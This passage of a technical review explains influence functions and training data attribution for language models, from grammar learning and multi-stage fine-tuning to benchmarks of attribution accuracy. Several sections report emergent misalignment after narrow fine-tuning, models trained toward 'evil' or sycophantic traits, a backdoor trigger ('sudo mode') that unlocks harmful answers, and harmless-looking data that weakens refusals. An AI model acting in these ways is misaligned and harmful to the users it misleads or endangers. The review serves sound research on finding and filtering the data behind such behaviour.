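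Ruis and colleagues checked the scores by retraining, though only for fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, removed 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned the original model again with five different orderings of the data. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those with the highest gradient dot products, and 38% after removing those with the highest influence scores. On multiple-choice questions, the corresponding figures were 81%, 79% and 74%, with large variation between runs. So influence scores can find examples that affect whether a model answers correctly, not only the probability of its answers. No one has run the same test on the pretraining documents behind the slope problems, which would require pretraining the model again.

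### Indirect evidence for grammar

Dai and colleagues did retrain from scratch, which was feasible because their models had only 67 million parameters. They wanted to know how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain the construction in question. They trained the models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

The queries were pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, "Raymond is selling this sketch" is correct, and the same sentence with "sketches" is not. Whether the model prefers the correct sentence is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so the researchers needed a smooth substitute. They took the difference $m$ between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences and used the loss

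$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

This is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the correct sentence and grows as the preference weakens or reverses. The query gradient therefore depends mostly on the pairs that are difficult for the model.

For each of the 15 grammatical points, the indirect evidence was the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences without the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing similar random sentences did, for every point and in each of five models that differed only in their random initial parameters. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points depending on the grammatical point. Each retrained model had the same initial parameters and data order as its original, and the test used pairs that hadn't gone into the ranking.

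The effect was also specific to each grammatical point. Removing the evidence for a point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing the evidence for a different point lowered it by a median of only 0.3. The high-ranking sentences therefore did more than help the model with language in general.

These sentences shared little more vocabulary with the queries than random ones did, but they often shared part of the grammatical structure. One example is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has no relative clause, but it helps with pairs that test which noun a word like "themselves" refers to when the subject contains one. For the 11 grammatical points where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the indirect evidence met the relevant conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as random sentences did, with a median of 4.7. Related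 grammatical points shared about 12% of their evidence on average, compared with 6% for unrelated ones.

Removing the indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contain the construction, for the five points with enough such sentences to test. But the indirect evidence was selected by its influence scores, while the 60,000 sentences were selected at random. The comparison therefore shows that the ranking found useful sentences, but it doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence.

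The retraining confirms that the top 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but it doesn't test the score of any single sentence. Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from grammar that the models had barely learned. On questions such as those that move the verb to the front, the original models were right only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A further drop can't mean that the models lost their grasp of the rule, but it may reflect a shift in their preferences for the particular words and sentence patterns in the test, which a program had generated from templates.

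## Tracing fine-tuned and unwanted behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller data set, such as examples of an assistant following instructions. The model's final behaviour then depends on both the pretraining and fine-tuning data sets, and on the loss used with each.

The influence formula reweights examples in a loss and assumes that the model's parameters minimise that loss. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption for pretraining examples, because it moves the parameters away from the pretraining minimum to lower a different loss on different data. Combining a pretraining text's gradient at the fine-tuned parameters with the curvature of the fine-tuning loss estimates the effect of adding the text to the fine-tuning data, not the effect of having had it in the pretraining data. This calculation is impossible if fine-tuning replaced the model's output layer, for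 example to sort texts into two classes, because the model then no longer predicts tokens.

### Multi-stage influence

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. Let $J_{\text{pt}}$ and $J_{\text{ft}}$ be the average losses in pretraining and fine-tuning. If a pretraining text $z_m$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the two stages end at

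$$\theta^{\text{pt}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ J_{\text{pt}}(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta),\qquad \theta^{\text{ft}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ J_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac\alpha2\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}(\epsilon)\rVert^2 .$$

The pretrained parameters move at the usual rate, $-H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g_m$. To find out how much of this movement reaches the fine-tuned model, set the gradient of the second objective to zero:

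$$\nabla J_{\text{ft}}(\theta^{\text{ft}}(\epsilon))+\alpha\left(\theta^{\text{ft}}(\epsilon)-\theta^{\text{pt}}(\epsilon)\right)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)\,\frac{d\theta^{\text{ft}}}{d\epsilon}=\alpha\,\frac{d\theta^{\text{pt}}}{d\epsilon}.$$

Solving for the rate and applying the chain rule to the query's loss leads to the multi-stage score,

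$$\mathcal I(z_m,z_q)=\alpha\,g_q^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g_m ,$$

with the query's gradient taken at the fine-tuned parameters and the training text's gradient at the pretrained ones. Bao and colleagues drop the leading $\alpha$ because it doesn't affect the ranking.

Giving a pretraining example extra weight shifts the pretrained parameters. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $\lambda_j$, a fraction $\alpha/(\lambda_j+\alpha)$ of that shift remains after fine-tuning, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Suppose pretraining on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 ends at 3, and fine-tuning on the number 10 with $\alpha=1$ then ends at 6.5. Extra weight on the 6 moves the pretrained value at a rate of 3 and the fine-tuned value at a rate of 1.5. If the fine-tuning loss had nine times the curvature,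 the second rate would fall to 0.3. Fine-tuning therefore reduces pretraining influence mainly in the directions that the fine-tuning data constrain most strongly.

The derivation assumes that both stages reached a minimum, that both matrices are invertible, and that fine-tuning included the penalty, which it ordinarily doesn't. Bao and colleagues justify adding the penalty afterwards by showing that fine-tuning moves the parameters very little. In two pairs of models, the distance was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. With $\alpha=0.0001$, the penalty would have added only 0.018 and 0.005 to final fine-tuning losses of 1.61 and 0.82. These figures show that the penalty is compatible with the finished models, but not that removing a pretraining text would have changed the models as the formula predicts. A short fine-tuning run keeps parameters near their starting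 point much as a penalty would, so one could try to work out $\alpha$ from the learning rate and the number of steps.

Bao and colleagues fit EK-FAC twice, once for each stage, to compute the score. They preselect candidate texts whose sentence embeddings are similar to the query's, rather than texts that share words with it.

They compared EK-FAC with other estimators on a simpler, single-stage problem, using the conjugate gradient method as the reference. The model was a small transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed, and they scored 500 training texts for each of ten queries.

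| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | – | None | 914 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | None | 1.25 hours |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.52 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | None | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 | 3.35 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.01 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

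Including preparation, EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients once there are at least five queries. The correlations are harder to interpret because the reference is conjugate gradients, not retraining or an exact solution. Bao and colleagues ran conjugate gradients on small batches, and Martens had warned that the method loses its advantage if the batch changes between steps. LiSSA and conjugate gradients approximate the same solution, so their correlation of 0.52 means that at least one of them was not close to it. TRAK estimates a different quantity, so its low correlation doesn't show that it would predict retraining badly.

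The test of the multi-stage formula itself used BLOOM-560m and its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m. Each query was a factual question with its answer, and each method had to rank sentences that state the fact above other candidates. With damping of 0.000001 or less, the multi-stage score did better than the single-stage score, BM25 and the gradient dot product. With damping of 0.0001, the differences between the three gradient-based scores were small. Even the best method was far from perfect. Also, finding a sentence that states a fact doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it.

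Bao and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced two outputs of dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters. The model claimed that fortune cookies originated in China, but the most influential Wikipedia article said that they are not a tradition there and probably came from Japan. When a user asked for a toxic comment about Asians, the model produced a racist insult. The most influential pretraining text for that output was a joking definition that mixes stereotypes with remarks about Chinese food. Bao and colleagues didn't remove either text and retrain the model, so the second example suggests where the bias may have come from but doesn't establish it.

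### What the loss on a sample answer measures

Much of the recent work on unwanted behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on other narrow data sets, such as bad medical advice, has a similar effect. Researchers want to know which fine-tuning examples are responsible.

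The usual query is one harmful answer, whose loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Many of those tokens reflect the topic, format or wording, so a training text can score highly without being related to the harm. Suppose the query's gradient is (3, 1), where the first component reflects the topic and the second the harmful trait. If we ignore curvature, a harmless text on the same topic with gradient (2, 0) scores 6, while a malicious text on another topic with gradient (0, 2) scores 2.

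One remedy is to compare two answers to the same question. If a harmless answer has the gradient (3, −1), subtracting it from the first answer's gradient leaves (0, 2), and the two training texts now score 0 and 4. Another remedy is to stop using the loss on an answer.

### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measure of how strongly a trait is present inside the model. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ when the model processes a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in those activations that corresponds to the trait. Earlier work on "persona vectors" had found such directions for traits like "evil" and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The strength of the trait is the inner product

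$$f_v(x;\theta)=v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

and the influence of a training example on it is

$$\mathcal I_v(z_m)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta).$$

A positive value means that more weight on the example strengthens the trait. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign.) The direction $v$ is the same for every query, but the formula takes the gradient at a sample answer $x_q$, so topic and wording can still have some effect. The formula leaves out the weights above layer $\ell$ because they can't change the activations at that layer.

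Two approximations avoid computing parameter gradients. The projection difference measures the difference along $v$ between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter omits the model's own answer and measures only how far the training example's activations point along $v$. Kowal and colleagues derive both by substituting the identity matrix, first for the Hessian and then for the matrix linking the two texts' activations. The last steps of the derivation are loose, since they treat a gradient as proportional to a difference between two activations.

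They tested all three methods and ordinary EK-FAC influence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The four fine-tuning data sets contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, each mixed half and half with good examples. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

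Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen scored only about 1 after training on the full data set and roughly ten times that after training on the selected subset.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence for both traits, and it was the best method for "evil" in Qwen on all four data sets. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. The vector filter worked well on Llama, but it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems, whose content is far from the trait. One limitation is that Kowal and colleagues took their sample answers from the same evaluation they used to measure the trait after retraining.

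They also grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One query was an answer about revenge that recommended buying a weapon but also mentioned identity verification and freedom of speech. For this query, ordinary influence ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Removing data by group again changed the "evil" score more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence.

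| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence | 1,161 seconds |

These times leave out fitting the inverse Hessian, which only the last two methods need. Concept Influence is therefore no faster than ordinary influence, but its approximations are faster.

The methods that need less compute also did well on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When Kowal and colleagues trained it on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its "evil" score was 0.8. All these "evil" scores are very low on a scale of 100, so this experiment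 tests the methods on a much weaker form of the behaviour.

### Removing bad advice

When training data mixes good and bad examples, a method can succeed just by telling them apart. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of career advice that were all wrong or unsafe. For their query, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its safety rating was from the average for that question. Safe and unsafe answers therefore counted in opposite directions, which cancelled much of what their gradients had in common.

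They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them, and fine-tuned again with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a model that classifies text as harmful or safe.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
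| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores distinguished between examples that a harmfulness classifier rated similarly. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place, as expected, since the other four fifths were also bad advice. Training on the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model.

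When Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal parts by influence and trained on each part alone, misalignment also generally rose with influence across the whole ranking. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Some of this difference may reflect how well the model learned the narrow task, because training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice within the training domain, from about 95% to slightly under 80%.

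EK-FAC was only slightly better than the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores curvature. Scores from other models were less useful than OLMo's own scores for filtering its data. On career and educational advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, although rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data by those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Paulo and colleagues don't have a convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

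### Harmless-looking data and mislabelled preferences

Ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's refusals. *Follow the Gradient* cites a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. After fine-tuning on these examples, more than 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

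*Follow the Gradient* applies this idea at a larger scale. It measures gradient similarity in a model's last four blocks of layers without a curvature correction, so its scores are not full influence functions. The first test compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one was more similar to a fine-tuned Mistral model's harmful answers 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The test did not include retraining the models without the code.

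The second test did involve retraining. The researchers ranked the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning data set, by similarity to a collection of unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model's safety ratings | Filtered by gradients |
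|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The filter reduced the attack success rate for all three models, but at least a third of the attacks still worked on two of them. It mostly preserved the models' other abilities. All the gradients came from one 0.6-billion-parameter model, so here the scores did carry over between model families. Such transfer may be easier when the aim is to find a broad fifth of a varied data set than when every example is bad advice. The removed data contained disproportionately many failed program runs and arithmetic word problems. Nobody has yet removed only those kinds of example to see whether they are responsible.

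*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. According to Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, the behaviour emerged in OLMo 2 during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. The study ranked the training pairs using a direction in the model's activations, not influence functions. Many of the top pairs contained harmful requests, with the answer that complied labelled as preferred over the one that refused. Swapping the preference labels on 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 78%. Swapping labels worked better than removing the pairs only when the number of pairs was large.

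### Use by developers

Anthropic used influence functions in its 2023 research, but that work wasn't part of a safety assessment for a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a review of training data and a case study of unexpected switches between languages. The review alone is not evidence that Anthropic used influence functions to assess the model, because a developer can review training data with keyword searches, classifiers or human readers.

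## Tests of whether the scores are right

Suppose a training text gets a high score for a model's statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. This could be taken to mean that the model would be less likely to make the statement if it had trained without the text, that the text is about Poland or its cities, or that the text says Warsaw is the capital. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A railway timetable that mentions Warsaw could make the model's statement slightly more probable without containing the fact. An encyclopedia entry that does contain it could have no measurable effect because many other texts contain it too.

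Each conclusion needs its own test. Testing whether a score predicts the effect of training without a text requires retraining the model. Testing whether high-scoring texts share a property with the query requires knowing which training texts have that property, and testing whether they state a fact requires a person or a program to check them. Studies of whether influence functions work have often tested only one of these, which partly explains why their findings differ.

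### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Hong and colleagues used to compare curvature approximations, is a common test of whether attribution scores predict retraining. Let $\theta_{S_j}$ be the parameters of a model trained on the subset $S_j$ of the training data, with all $M$ subsets the same size, and let $f$ be an output such as the log-probability of the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between these outputs and the summed scores of each subset's members:

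$$\text{LDS}(z_q)=\rho\left(\Big[f(z_q;\theta_{S_j})\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}\mathcal I(z_i,z_q)\Big]_{j=1}^{M}\right).$$

For example, four training examples, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, might have influence scores of 5, 2, −1 and 1, and a researcher could train a separate model on each of four of the possible pairs.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
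|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 7 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| $a, c$ | 4 | 2 | −1.9 | 3 |
| $b, d$ | 3 | 3 | −1.4 | 2 |
| $c, d$ | 0 | 4 | −2.6 | 4 |

Two neighbouring ranks are swapped, which gives an LDS of 0.8. With only four subsets, a random order would score at least 0.8 one time in six, so real tests use many more subsets and average over many queries.

Some errors in the scores don't affect the LDS. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of the subsets unchanged. Subtracting 3 from every score also leaves it unchanged, because each sum falls by 6, but $b$ and $d$ would then appear to make the query less probable. A high LDS is therefore evidence that the scores order the examples well, but not that the sizes or even the signs of the scores are right.

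According to Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *DATE-LM*, computing the LDS also requires hundreds of retrained models, which is infeasible beyond smaller language models. The available results come from small or fine-tuned models. The refined EK-FAC solutions of Wang and colleagues reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, a correlation that accounts for a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Noise between training runs lowers the correlation, so the influence scores may be somewhat better than it suggests. Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments by Quirke and colleagues in which K-FAC matched the effect of removing a single example (leave-one-out) more closely than TrackStar did.

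### Finding examples of the right kind

A test that takes much less computation is to check whether the top-ranked examples belong to the expected category. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran this test on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that influence scores performed poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and computed influence with LiSSA, DataInf and the gradient dot product. Their baseline compared the model's activations for the training and test texts, which requires no gradients.

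In the first task, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful requests and compliant answers with different numbers of harmless instructions. The queries were harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, and the researchers expected harmful training examples to rank first. The second task used examples in known classes: five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, and ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The researchers expected an example from the same class as the query. In the third task, they trained the model to give harmful answers when a request ended in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", and looked for training examples with the same phrase.

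The table gives the percentage of queries whose top-ranked example was of the expected kind. The influence columns show the best of the three estimates in each case.

| Task | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, activations | Mistral, influence | Mistral, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of examples | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 52.5 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 98.3 |
| Harmful data, 8% | 7.3 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
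| Emotions | 33.2 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 73.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

When 8% of the data is harmful, a random choice picks a harmful example 8% of the time. On Llama 2, the gradient dot product picked one for 0.1% of queries and LiSSA for 0.3%. For a query about insider trading, both methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first, whereas the activation baseline chose instructions for identity theft. Results so far below chance suggest that something consistently pushed harmless examples to the top. Perhaps a few of them had very large gradients and ranked first for almost every query, as mislabelled digits did for Barshan and colleagues. Normalising the gradients might have helped, but none of the three influence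 estimates does this.

The baseline looks weaker further down the ranking. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 for Mistral contained only 16% of the harmful examples, though the top 20 from the influence estimates contained even fewer, at 10% to 11%.

A training example in the same category as the query didn't necessarily influence the model's response. But fine-tuning Llama 2 gave separate evidence that the harmful examples, as a group, caused the harmful behaviour. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time after training on harmless examples alone and 90% of the time after training on a mixture of harmless and harmful ones. A ranking that puts harmless examples first is therefore of little use for finding the cause.

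Li and colleagues also retrained the models on the examples each method selected in the second task. For emotions and sentence transformations, models trained on the baseline's selection did better than those trained on the influence selections. For arithmetic, every selection worked about as well as the full data set.

### Three proposed causes

Li and colleagues' first explanation is that the estimates barely correct for curvature. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, which reduces influence to the gradient dot product. Their formula for the difference between the two matrices is $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$. The formula is accurate only if the curvature is small compared with the damping. In a direction with a curvature of 10 and damping of 0.1, for example, the damped inverse is 0.099 and $1/\lambda$ is 10, so the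 difference is 9.9, but the formula gives 1,000. A low-rank Hessian has few directions with high curvature, but text gradients may be especially large in them.

The results suggest that the curvature correction had little effect in these experiments. LiSSA and the gradient dot product were often right for nearly the same percentage of queries. With one trigger phrase on Llama 2, both were right for 72.0%. However, Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with simulated matrices instead of the models' own Hessians, and they didn't test EK-FAC. Their results are stronger evidence against the estimates they used than against the influence formula.

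The second explanation is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The influence scores gave poor and unstable results at checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, while the activation baseline stayed accurate. The stage of training could matter because an example the model fits very closely has almost no gradient. This could also help explain the below-chance results if the model fitted the harmful examples more closely than the harmless ones.

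The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters a distance of about 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning broke its safety training. However, the influence formula multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so it measures how far the parameters move in the direction that changes the query's loss, not the total length of the shift. If the query's gradient is (3, 0), a shift of (1, 0) changes the loss by 3, while an equally long shift of (0, 1) doesn't change it.

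The measured distances fit this objection. The harmless and harmful models each moved about 0.13 but ended up about 0.18 apart, so they moved roughly at right angles to each other. The overall direction doesn't track behaviour well either, since the models trained on harmful and mixed data behaved alike but ended up 0.16 apart. A fair test of the third explanation would measure the component of each shift along the gradients of harmful answers.

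Later experiments with EK-FAC were more encouraging. Kowal et al. and Paulo et al. used it on models of about the same size and reduced unwanted behaviour by removing the highest-ranked fine-tuning examples. But in both studies, simpler methods came close to ordinary influence or beat it.

### A common benchmark

DATE-LM is a benchmark meant to make such comparisons fairer. Each method scores the same training data for the same queries, and a fixed procedure uses the scores to select examples. The benchmark then either checks the selected examples against known labels or trains a model on them. Its tasks are choosing training data, filtering out toxic data, and finding the texts that support a fact. DATE-LM tested EK-FAC and DataInf on the last two tasks.

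Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best across all tasks and that simpler baselines, such as a language model that classifies texts, sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. Results could also depend heavily on the test's design. In one version of the toxicity task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Another version adds toxic requests that the assistant refuses, and the attribution methods did substantially worse on it. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour, so a method that does well only in the first version may be detecting the subject rather than the unsafe behaviour.

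This difference matters when filtering a real data set, because developers add refusals to make a model safer. A filter that removes them along with the harmful answers could do more harm than good.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods with each other instead of with labels or retraining. The methods use gradients, the model's own activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five data sets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 training texts in each case.

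Methods from different groups generally ranked the texts very differently. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. This limits how many of the methods can predict retraining well. If two rankings are uncorrelated, their correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the true effects must satisfy

$$r_1^2+r_2^2\le 1.$$

If two methods give uncorrelated scores and one method's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects, the other's can have a correlation of at most 0.44 with them. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence about whether the scores are right, because both methods can make the same error.

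Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores predict which of two random texts another method ranks higher, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only pairs of methods from the same group consistently exceeded 75%. Across groups, only comparisons between shared words and text embeddings exceeded 65%.

Gradient similarity predicted the choices of an influence estimate well, even though the rank correlation between the two was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual texts without agreeing on the full ranking. There may be a simpler explanation. Their test learns, separately for each query, whether to follow the first method's order or reverse it, so it would be 100% accurate for two exactly opposite rankings. For one query the expected accuracy is about

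$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that the two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy together with an average correlation near zero would then mean that the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others. Gradient similarity would be a poor substitute for the influence estimate in that case, because nobody would know in advance which queries to reverse.

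In 60 sets of nearest neighbours examined by hand, BM25 often matched texts because they contained the same prompt template. The gradient, activation and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. These methods seem to have matched texts by type of answer instead of topic.

The low agreement between groups is a reason for caution about using one method to preselect texts for another, as Grosse and colleagues did with their word-based filter.

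### Training with and without a property

A test of whether scores find the right texts is more convincing if researchers know which texts the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by training models with and without sentences that have a particular property:

1. Separate the sentences that have the property from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another on only the rest, starting from the same initial parameters.
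3. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the training sentences for those queries and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The models used the GPT-2 design, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each query is a pair of sentences, one correct ($s^+$) and one incorrect ($s^-$), that differ only in the point being tested. The main ranking uses the difference between a training sentence's influence on the two,

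$$\mathcal I(z_m,s^+)-\mathcal I(z_m,s^-),$$

which should cancel much of the influence of the words they share.

The table shows results for four grammatical constructions in the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The accuracy column compares how often the full and filtered models choose the correct sentence. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten training sentences that contain the construction.

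| Construction | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full → filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1 → 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words licensed by negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0 → 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which" with its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7 → 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
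| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0 → 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC's precision ranged from 86% for "there" to 30% for reflexives. Word search with BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, roughly matched K-FAC on "which", and did worse than K-FAC on the other two.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is not very surprising, because BM25 was searching for the same words that defined the right answer. The two sentences in a pair may differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the reflexive sentences in the corpus by looking for these words.

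The labels for the other constructions contain errors. In a manual check, 38% of the sentences that the filter for "which" selected did not have the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Even a perfect method would therefore score well below 100% on that row. The filter for "there" was much better. It was wrong on 7% of its selections and missed 22% of the real cases.

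A method can have high precision without finding what the model learned from. For reflexives, precision was higher in the models trained on less text. But the smallest of these models preferred the correct sentence only 58% of the time, and removing the reflexive sentences raised this to 62%. Since the removal didn't hurt its overall performance, the model had probably learned little about reflexives from them, and the scores probably reflected resemblance more than the source of an ability.

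Sindlinger and colleagues also compared precision on queries that depended on the removed sentences with precision on queries that the model had not learned. Precision was usually higher for the first group, which suggests that the rankings reflect learning, but the difference was rather small for reflexives and "which".

Many of the top-ranked sentences without the construction were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model choose "himself" because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. But the sentences that did have the construction mostly contained the same key word as the query. In the largest model, 96% of the retrieved reflexive sentences did, as did 79% of those with words licensed by negation. The result is therefore better evidence that influence finds the same words in the same construction than that it finds a general grammatical rule.

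In ordinary use, a researcher has the model's output but no incorrect version of it to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "there", "which" and facts. It worked much worse for reflexives and words licensed by negation, so the table's figures for those two are higher than a search without the subtraction would give.

Scores labeled K-FAC can also differ considerably depending on how they are computed. On 16 pairs per construction, Sindlinger and colleagues compared compressed versions of the score with Grosse and colleagues' approach, which keeps full training gradients and simplifies the query gradients. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75. Precision differed by at most 6 percentage points, so methods can have similar precision but very different rankings.

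### Facts without a clear source

Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, each relating two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They limited the test to facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

For the facts the full model knew, they then removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named just one, unless that entity was very common. Removing every sentence that named "France", for example, would have affected far more than one fact.

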